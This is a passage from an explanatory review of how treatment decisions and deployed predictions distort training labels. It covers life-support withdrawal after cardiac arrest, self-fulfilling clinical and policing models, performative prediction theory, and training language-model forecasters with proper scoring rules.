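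The 63.8% includes every case in which at least one expert was hopeful, so a larger panel would probably have produced a higher figure. The median estimate was below 1%. The figure is therefore not the share of patients who might well have lived, and it doesn't show that the withdrawals were wrong. A family can reasonably choose withdrawal when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely disabilities.

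The researchers checked the experts in two ways. They showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, without telling them, and the median change was zero steps on the seven-step scale. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and hid the outcome. The experts' median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and none of the estimates was below 25%.

These results show that the experts were consistent and could recognise patients who were going to recover. But the summaries of the 30 recovered patients ran up to hospital discharge, so they may have included signs of improvement that a patient who died on day three never had time to show. For the uncertain cases, the experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned their profession from records in which withdrawal hides mistakes. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that both facts may have influenced the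 estimates. Experts at the hospital that treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders.

### Choosing a label

Researchers training a model on such data must decide how to handle the uncertain cases. Most studies count the deaths as poor outcomes. Every mistaken withdrawal then becomes an example of a patient who could not recover, so the model partly learns which patients doctors used to give up on. Schoeffer and colleagues note that it is contradictory to assume past decisions were perfect while building a model to improve on them.

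Leaving out the uncertain cases creates selective labels. Doctors continued support for many of the remaining patients because they saw some hope. In the Pittsburgh data, the recovery rate is 26% if every uncertain case counts as a poor outcome, 65% if the uncertain cases are left out, and 86% if every uncertain case counts as a recovery. Elmer and colleagues consider the range from 26% to 86% too wide to be useful for prognosis.

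Researchers can also fill in, or impute, each missing outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on life support. But patients with the worst signs may have no close enough match. Weighting the known cases has the same problem. The data also lacked some of what influenced the decisions, such as what families told the doctors.

Expert estimates cover the patients the other methods miss, but someone has to combine them. If two experts say 0% and one says 25%, the average is about 8%, which none of them believes. Taking the highest estimate assumes the most hopeful expert is right. Using only the cases where experts agree excludes the patients whose outcomes are most in doubt, and experts who agree can still be wrong.

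#### Ten models that look alike

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They used 2,676 patients from a single US medical centre, 1,650 of whom had died after withdrawal, and trained ten models that differed only in how they handled those deaths. They then tested each model on patients with known outcomes, and counted how many of the withdrawn patients it gave a 1% chance of recovery or less. Six of the ten are shown here:

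| Treatment of the withdrawal deaths | AUC on known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as poor outcomes | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and weight the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Copy the most similar known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

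The usual test cannot distinguish these models, but a hospital that withdrew support at 1% would treat about half of these patients as hopeless under the first model and almost none under the last. Part of the gap arises because the researchers converted each expert's range to its upper end, so "above 1% and up to 5%" became 5%, which raised the expert-based models' estimates. Recorded outcomes cannot show whether this choice was right either.

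The models also ranked patients differently, so raising or lowering all of one model's probabilities would not make them match another's. For 323 of the withdrawn patients (19.6%), at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The model trained on the most hopeful estimates gave one patient a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients gave that patient under 5%. For another patient, these two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

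Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers instead predict something they can observe, such as how experts have assessed similar patients. A doctor could compare that prediction with real assessments and would know that it summarized opinion, but the family still could not learn from it whether the patient would wake.

### Agreement with outcomes or with experts

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes reporting two separate scores. The first compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients whose outcomes are known. The second is the average distance, across uncertain cases, between the model's prediction and the mean of the experts' estimates.

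They used 2,497 patients from a single-centre registry covering the same years as the Pittsburgh study, including 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 uncertain cases. Their neural network was trained to minimise

error on known outcomes + λ × average of (prediction − experts' mean)²,

where the second term covers only the uncertain cases. With λ = 0, the model ignores the experts. A larger λ pulls its predictions for the uncertain cases towards their estimates. The researchers could also give extra weight to known poor outcomes, which pushes all the predictions down.

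| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores experts | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The model that ignored the experts predicted known outcomes well, but its estimates for the uncertain cases differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. Pulling the model strongly toward the experts' estimates reduced this gap to about five points but made its probabilities for patients with known outcomes much less accurate. About 68% of those patients recovered, so assigning each of them a 68% chance would give a Brier score of about 0.218, far better than the strongly pulled model's 0.407 and slightly better than the moderate model's 0.230. The AUC hardly changed because it depends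 only on how patients are ranked.

The strongly aligned model's small distance from the experts is also less impressive than it looks, because most of their estimates were close to zero. The model came close to them partly by giving very low chances to nearly all the uncertain cases, even to patients whom every expert had put above 1%.

An invented example shows why the two scores conflict. Take 200 patients with identical recorded features. Of the 100 with known outcomes, 60 recovered. For the other 100, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of recovery is 5%. The model has to give all 200 the same prediction, but 60% fits the known outcomes and 5% fits the experts' estimates. If the experts are right, 65 of the 200 would recover with continued support, so the best prediction for the next such patient is 32.5%. If the experts are too pessimistic and the true figure is 30%, the best prediction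 is 45%. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases, and a test on known outcomes would favour 60% over either of these predictions.

Better data could reduce the conflict. The network had only nine basic features, including age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the experts had seen scans and full case histories. With more information, a model might distinguish the patients whom experts considered hopeless from those who recovered. The experts' estimates would still be untested, and Shen and colleagues say that a model's agreement with them is not evidence that it has found the true chances of recovery.

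### Randomised trials have the same gap

Randomised drug trials usually leave decisions about life support to doctors and families. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues, 2026) reviews a re-analysis of a trial that compared two heart-rhythm drugs, amiodarone and lidocaine, with a placebo after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew life support from about 14% of patients on each drug and 10.8% of those on the placebo. When the analysis counted deaths after withdrawal like any other deaths, neither drug significantly improved survival. Other assumptions about these patients gave larger estimated benefits, especially for amiodarone. The reviewers conclude that no statistical model can establish which assumption is right.

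Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, found that only 17 of 69 recent trials in patients with brain injuries reported how often doctors withdrew life support, so readers of most trials cannot tell how large the problem might be. The researchers also simulated trials in which some of the patients who died after withdrawal would have recovered well. When doctors did not know who had received the treatment being tested, these deaths made effective treatments look weaker and harmful ones look less harmful. Across all the simulations, these deaths changed whether the result was statistically significant in a median of 22.1% of trials. That figure depends on the assumed rates of mistaken withdrawal, which ranged from 2% to 20%.

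### Places where life support continued

Some hospitals have continued support for patients with poor signs. Petzinka, Endisch and colleagues (2018), in *Unresponsive wakefulness or coma after cardiac arrest*, identified 89 patients who had left intensive care in a coma or with their eyes open but unresponsive. They followed up 63, of whom only two had improved beyond that state. Late recovery was rare, but two in 63 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, far above the 1% that matters to doctors. These patients had spent a median of 27 days in intensive care, and anyone who woke earlier was not in the group. The result therefore supports a poor prognosis after several weeks of unresponsiveness, but provides little evidence about a prognosis made on day three.

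Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues cite this follow-up in *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2021) as evidence that their Berlin hospital's prognoses were rarely self-fulfilling. In their own study, 18 patients who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day had almost no electrical brain activity five to 14 days after cardiac arrest. Seventeen had a poor outcome, but a 67-year-old woman recovered. The doctors knew the test results, which may have influenced some of the decisions that led to the 17 poor outcomes.

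Patients in countries where withdrawal is uncommon provide a better comparison. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn support more than 72 hours after the arrest. They matched as many of them as they could with patients in South Korea and Italy whose doctors had continued support. Matched patients had a similar estimated chance of withdrawal and the same number of unfavourable signs listed in European guidelines.

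| | South Korean matches | Italian matches |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, patients with at least two unfavourable signs | 0 of 133 | 0 of 69 |
| Good outcome, all matched patients | 55 of 298 (18%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Only one of the matched patients in the withdrawal group had a good outcome, defined as being able to manage basic daily activities independently after six months.

This is good evidence that, for patients with at least two unfavourable signs, it is usually correct to count a death after withdrawal as a poor outcome. None of the 413 South Koreans and Italians with at least two signs, including the unmatched patients, had a good outcome, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the rate of good outcomes is about 0.7%. Some survived with severe disabilities, including 15% of the matched South Koreans and 25% of the matched Italians. The Pittsburgh study would have counted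 any of these survivors who were conscious when they left hospital as recoveries, so the two studies' labels are not quite equivalent. Lagebrant and colleagues reported similar results when they counted severe disability as a good outcome.

The same comparison suggests that the usual label is often wrong for patients with fewer than two signs. All the good outcomes came from this group, so its recovery rate must have been higher than the 18% and 26% for all matched patients. But only 60% of the withdrawn patients had South Korean matches and only 33% had Italian matches, and few of the comparison patients had the highest estimated chances of withdrawal. Doctors in the trials may also have had unrecorded reasons for pessimism. Even a perfect comparison would give only an average recovery rate, not the outcome for each patient that a training label requires.

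Doctors can tell some of these patients apart by waiting. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management*, about 13% of patients looked the same on early examination as those who never woke, but began to recover after 72 hours. About 80% of this group had a good neurological outcome at six months. A hospital that withdrew support on the second day would have recorded them all as deaths.

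*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* recommends longer observation when the prognosis is unclear, provided this fits the goals of care agreed with the family. Following this advice would give patients more time and produce real outcomes for some cases that now have none. However, months of support often require a breathing tube through the neck and a feeding tube into the stomach. Families who accept this may differ from those who refuse, so the new labels would also come from a selected group of patients.

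## Predictions that change the outcomes they are later trained on

Most of the models described so far learned from decisions that people had made without them. Once a hospital or bank starts using a model, its predictions affect later decisions. If those decisions change the outcomes used to retrain the model, a feedback loop forms. For example, a bank that charges more interest to applicants its model rates as risky may then retrain the model on defaults that the higher interest helped to cause.

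### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if using it helps to bring about the predicted outcome, as in the bank example, and self-defeating if using it helps to prevent that outcome. Mertens (2024) points out in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* that many medical tests are meant to be self-defeating. For example, a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, may have both breasts removed to prevent the cancer.

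According to Mertens, a prediction is self-fulfilling only if someone believes it, someone acts on it, that action can affect the outcome, and the predicted outcome then happens. A rain forecast fails the third condition because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Mertens also counts a prediction as self-fulfilling if it changed only how the outcome came about, as when a patient died after doctors withdrew life support but would have died anyway.

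Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example that includes retraining. ECMO is a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital trains a model on its records from 2015 to 2020 and stops offering ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, such patients do not receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those years, the model predicts a 0% chance for them. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital's data from those years cannot show this because no such patients received it.

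A model's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to its use. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of an ageing population. During the first wave of COVID-19, the mix of patients changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched off its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The definition of an outcome can change too, as it did for sepsis in 2016.

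All of these changes look alike in routine monitoring, where each appears as predictions that no longer match the outcomes. The usual response, retraining on recent data, makes sense when the population has aged, but in the ECMO example it turned a low estimate into a hopeless one.

### The radiotherapy example

A model can also do harm while its measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the clinic decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours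 respond better to radiation, so the clinic has taken the treatment away from the patients it helped most.

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on the AUC. The clinic has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and treats only those with a predicted survival chance above 60%.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 70% | 70% |
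| Survival with fast tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC compares every survivor with every patient who died. Before the change, 120 patients survived and 80 died, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 3,500 of them the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,600 pairs both patients had the same kind of tumour, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is therefore (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600, or about 0.60. After the change, 100 patients survived and 100 died, which is 20 more deaths than before. Of the 10,000 pairs this makes, 4,900 are correct and 4,200 are ties, giving an AUC of 0.70. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the clinic has made the prospects of patients with slow and fast tumours more unequal.

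#### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the use of a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the previous policy. They call it self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after the model is put into use. This definition of self-fulfilling is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns how well the model ranks patients, not whether any one prediction came true.

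Their main result is that a substantial set of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. It applies to a model with a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, under three assumptions:

- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If a treatment helps both patients with better prospects and those with worse prospects, and everyone used to receive it, restricting it to the first group always harms the second and never lowers the model's AUC. This is true however well the model performed beforehand, so a good score on historical data doesn't rule out the harm. In simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

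Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens, and whether this is good depends on which group has moved:

| Treatment before | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
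| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Real treatment policies are rarely so simple, and the researchers offer the table as a way to look for harm after a hospital has used a model without properly testing it. But the first row is plausible, because doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, and monitoring that would not have caught the harm in the radiotherapy example.

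#### Calibration before and after

Checking calibration after deployment would have revealed the problem in this example, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result in the same setting. If a model is well calibrated on the historical data and still well calibrated once doctors act on it, then it has changed no outcomes, because for every group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. The proof doesn't carry over directly to every real model, because with many features, benefits and harms could cancel out among patients with the same score.

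This result makes it hard to treat stable calibration as a sign of success, because a model meant to improve treatment should make its original predictions wrong. However, a change in calibration could be caused by a benefit, a harm or something outside the hospital.

Retraining also removes the mismatch between predictions and outcomes that could warn the clinic of a problem. If the clinic retrains the model on its new records, the model will predict 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. The clinic will go on treating the same patients, and next year's outcomes will match the predictions.

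### A warning system that seems to get worse

The opposite mistake is to abandon a model because people acted on its warnings and prevented the outcomes it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment prevents the fall in blood pressure, the warning looks like a false alarm.

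Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would develop low blood pressure, making 105 cases. If treatment cuts the rate among flagged patients to 20%, the total falls to 65. The model then seems to overestimate the flagged patients' risk by a factor of three, and its AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.61. This case belongs in the last row of the table, where a lower AUC indicates a benefit.

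Someone who sees only the falling AUC might switch the system off, and 40 more patients in every 1,000 would then develop low blood pressure. Retraining could have the same result. In the new records, only 20% of patients with these warning signs develop low blood pressure. If the hospital issues alerts only above 30%, the retrained model will no longer flag these patients, doctors will stop treating them early, and the rate will return to 60%. Retraining on the records from that period will bring the alerts back.

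Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow the model's recommendations. If doctors usually follow them, the model may appear inaccurate because treatment prevented the falls in blood pressure it predicted. But a model that flagged the wrong patients would also produce many alerts followed by no fall in blood pressure, so this pattern does not prove that the model works.

### Performative prediction

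Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence the data they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution *D*, which describes how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with *D*(θ), the distribution that arises when people use a model with parameters θ. The error that matters to the user is then the performative risk,

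PR(θ) = the average error of model θ on cases drawn from *D*(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases they are tested on, which leads to two different goals. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data its own use would produce.

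#### Stable is not the same as best

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same math can describe a bank with two equal-sized groups of borrowers. If the bank's predictions had no influence, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would default. But the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2.

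The first model predicts that 60% of the riskier group will default. Once the bank uses it, 62% default. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 62%, and 62.4% default. Further retraining settles on the stable model, which predicts 62.5%, and 62.5% default.

The optimal model is miscalibrated, predicting 66.7% when only 63.3% of the group then default, but its Brier score is 0.2333, slightly better than the stable model's 0.2344. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, it pushes their default rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when the rates are closer to 0% or 100%. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest prediction error, which the bank achieves partly by causing more risky borrowers to default. A bank that wanted fewer defaults would have to include that aim in what it measures.

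A stable model can be just as bad for the people whose outcomes it predicts. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable because using it produces the 70% and 30% survival rates it predicts, yet fewer patients survive than before the clinic had a model.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why developers usually reach the stable model before the optimal one. To check that a model is stable, developers only need to retrain it on the data its use produces and see whether it changes. To show that it is optimal, they must compare it with every other possible model on the data each would produce, and they have usually tried only a few.

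#### When retraining settles

In the loan example, each round of retraining leaves a fifth of the previous distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles in this way if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The error function's minimum curvature, γ, is how sharply error grows around the best model, and β is how fast the function's slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

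If people respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The blood pressure alerts that disappear and return follow the same pattern.

#### Strong influence and a changing world

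The 2020 result left open what happens when a model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video *x* and gives more prominence to those with higher predictions. Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

α*f**(*x*) + β*f*(*x*),

where *f**(*x*) is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and *f*(*x*) is the current prediction. The numbers α and β measure the strength of the signal and of the model's influence (this β is unrelated to the one in Perdomo and colleagues' condition). Each time the platform retrains, it applies a penalty δ that shrinks large predictions. The new prediction is then

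(α*f**(*x*) + β*f*(*x*)) / (1 + δ).

Hardt proves that, for a positive α, repeated retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Retraining therefore converges even when the influence β is very strong, provided the penalty δ is large enough.

If two videos have stable signals of 3 and 6 minutes, and α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 5, the predictions settle at 1 and 2 minutes, while people watch for 6 and 12. The predictions rank the videos correctly but are far too low. Without the penalty, a model that began by predicting 0 minutes for the first video would then predict 3, 12 and 39 minutes, and its predictions would keep rising.

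The ranking also stays correct only if the platform influences every video to a similar degree. If β were 5 for the first video and 3 for the second, the predictions would settle at three and two minutes, and the worse video would rank higher. Hardt shows that developers can calculate β from two successive rounds of retraining, but only if the assumed formula holds and outside conditions stay the same.

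*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) drops that last condition. In its theory, a share α of the data at each time comes from a source that may change, but not because of the model, and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. With a larger unaffected share, retraining can still approach the stable model when the model's influence on the remaining data is stronger. The stable model itself changes when outside conditions do. Retraining can keep up with slow changes, but when conditions fluctuate quickly, each new model is out of date by the time it is used.

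None of these theorems guarantees that the model will converge to something useful. If a hospital has always undertreated a group of patients, their poor survival could be part of the stable signal.

### Police patrols in Oakland

In some loops, the predictions change only which outcomes get recorded. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and these crimes enter the same records.

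The researchers modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in another. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with probabilities that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second area. With rates so close, the shift would be extremely slow, and a police force would not see this result within a few years.

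A larger difference between areas has a faster effect. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data on the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded drug incidents. The first had 609 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, and the second had 379 and 2.82. In proportion to drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each, with old records gradually dropping out, the model came to send every patrol there.

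Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, because residents can report them wherever the police are. When the researchers gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Their formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct share of 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

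Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If an area receives 90% of the patrols, the system ignores 90% of the crimes officers find there and 10% of those found in the other area. If the two areas have equal crime rates, 90 discoveries in the first and 10 in the second would become nine in each. The method has the same purpose as inverse-probability weighting.

In the urn simulations, this correction brought the patrols to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also tested it with an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system, over 300 simulated years. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that share.

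The simulations show how such a system can go wrong even when police records are accurate for the places officers visit, but they don't measure what happened in any city. They also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the predictions are partly self-defeating, and reweighting the discovered crimes cannot recover how many crimes would have happened without the patrols.

### Hospital models retrained after use

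Hospital models can change the outcomes themselves. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They used models that predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

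| Scenario | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new model to predict death | 8% to 15% of specificity for the new model |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms.

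The first result is confounding by treatment, as in the pneumonia data, but here the model prompts the treatment. When doctors respond to an alert and save the patient, the patient's record shows dangerous signs followed by survival. A model retrained on such records is less able to identify which signs lead to death.

In the second scenario, one model can spoil the data for another. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a system that prevents kidney injury also prevents some deaths. A developer who later builds a model to predict death may not know that the earlier system influenced the records. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an account from Mount Sinai, where Vaid works, adds that any data from patients whose care a model has influenced may be unsuitable for training other models, because nobody knows all the connections between outcomes.

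In the third scenario, the hospital acts on one prediction, which makes the other out of date. New measurements could correct this, but they may be expensive or impractical.

HealthDay (2023) reports that no way of updating the models preserved their performance in every setting. The researchers used real patient records but simulated the models' effect on care, so their figures show how large the problem could be. The loss in performance at a real hospital would depend on how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatments worked.

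### Keeping some cases outside the loop

#### A group whose care ignores the model

The most direct remedy is to keep a comparison group whose care does not depend on the predictions. The group's outcomes show what happens without the model. If the model's accuracy changes even in this group, the cause is something other than the feedback loop between predictions and outcomes.

The group can also supply training data. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) analyses a predictor of what would happen if nobody used the model. Under the paper's assumptions, this predictor stays the same when developers retrain it, because its target does not depend on the predictions. It won't have the lowest error once doctors act on it, but in the blood pressure example it would keep predicting a 60% risk for the flagged patients, so the alerts would continue.

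Withholding alerts would harm some of the patients in the group. If the hospital withheld 5% of its alerts at random, then for every 1,000 patients, five of the 100 flagged would receive no early treatment. Three of those five would develop low blood pressure, compared with one if doctors had received the alerts. Five patients are also too few for a useful estimate. To estimate the 60% risk to within about ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 100 untreated patients, and around 40 of them would suffer a fall in blood pressure that an alert could have prevented.

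For a serious condition, a comparison group is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps. Once the evidence shows that it does, withholding the model from some patients becomes much harder to defend. But without a current comparison group, later retraining has to rely on older records, which become less useful as patients and treatments change.

#### Randomised deployment

A doctor who receives alerts for only some patients may learn from them in ways that affect how they treat the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign caregivers to work with or without the model. Researchers then compare patient outcomes between the two groups rather than the model's accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, they would find 60% survival without the model and 50% with it, regardless of any change in the AUC.

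Even with a difference this large, researchers who randomised patients individually would need nearly 400 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Randomising whole clinics usually requires more patients, because those at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials can be expensive, hard to organise and sometimes unethical, and can take several years. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, the model may be outdated by the time the results arrive. For a trial under way when the definition of sepsis changed, both the outcome and the standard of care would have changed.

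Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces a model is quicker and doesn't require withholding the model from anyone. But the hospital may have hired more nurses or changed other treatments in the same period, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the model's.

#### Recording when doctors act on a prediction

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record how and when predictions influence care. The record should include at least the prediction, whether a doctor saw it, and what treatment followed. Developers can then identify the affected patients, and may be able to use the weighting methods for confounding by treatment to estimate their risk without treatment.

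Recording withholds nothing from patients, so it raises fewer ethical difficulties than a comparison group. But it requires extra work from staff, and the record may still be misleading. A log can show that an alert appeared before a doctor gave fluids, but not whether the doctor would have given them anyway. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there are also no similar untreated patients for the weighting to use, and developers would again have to withhold some alerts.

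## Training language models on outcomes once they are known

The outcomes of past events are already known, and a forecast cannot change them. Developers can therefore train a language model on past events without waiting for labels or creating a feedback loop, as long as they hide from the model everything published after the date of the forecast.

Someone who follows the news would remember the outcomes of many of these events, but a language model knows nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest material in its original training data. A model with a June 2024 cutoff can make a genuine forecast about an election in November 2024, even if its developers train it in 2026. *OpenForecaster*, a summary of one such project, points out that developers who used future events would have to wait weeks for any useful feedback.

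### How Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster

Turtel and colleagues turned news articles into training questions and answers as follows:

1. Freeze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date, leaving out any article without a clear publication date.
2. Use only those articles to write yes-or-no questions about events that should be settled after that date, such as political decisions or company announcements.
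3. Give each question to a separate language model, the resolver, which can read later sources and determines whether the event happened. Discard any question it can't settle with high confidence.
4. Have the model in training reason about each question four times, using only information from before the cutoff date, and give a probability each time.
5. Score all four forecasts against the resolver's answer and subtract their average score from each.
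6. Adjust the model so that reasoning with an above-average score becomes more likely and reasoning with a below-average score becomes less likely.

The resolver was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stayed fixed during training. It never saw the forecasts, so the model being trained could not improve its score by writing persuasively.

For example, the four forecasts might be 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. If the event happens, the forecasts of 60% and 80% score above average, and training reinforces the reasoning behind them. If it doesn't happen, training reinforces the reasoning behind 30% and 50%. A single outcome always favours the highest forecast if the event happens and the lowest if it doesn't, even if 60% was the best estimate. The method relies on many questions to balance this out.

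### Why honest probabilities score best

Turtel and colleagues used the log score. For a forecast *p*, the score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. If the true chance is 70%, the scores work out like this:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
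| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% scores slightly better than one who honestly says 70% when it happens, but much worse when it doesn't. For a true chance *q* and a forecast *p*, the average score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the honest forecast has the best average score.

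A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another example. Some scores that look reasonable lack the property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it believes an event is 70% likely, it can expect to score 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a model only for choosing the right answer made its probabilities less reliable.

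Honesty here means giving the probability that best fits the evidence the model has. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a forecaster's shortfall into two parts, both of which a proper score penalises. The information gap is the loss from not finding evidence that was available on the date of the forecast, and the reporting gap is the loss from giving the wrong probability for the evidence it found.

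This property can be lost when developers divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, a common training step meant to give every group a similar influence on the model. For example, a group might contain just two forecasts, 70% and 90%, when the true chance is 70%. The 90% forecast scores 0.25 points higher than the other if the event happens and 1.10 points lower if it doesn't, so it does worse on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so training favours the 90% forecast because it scores higher more often.

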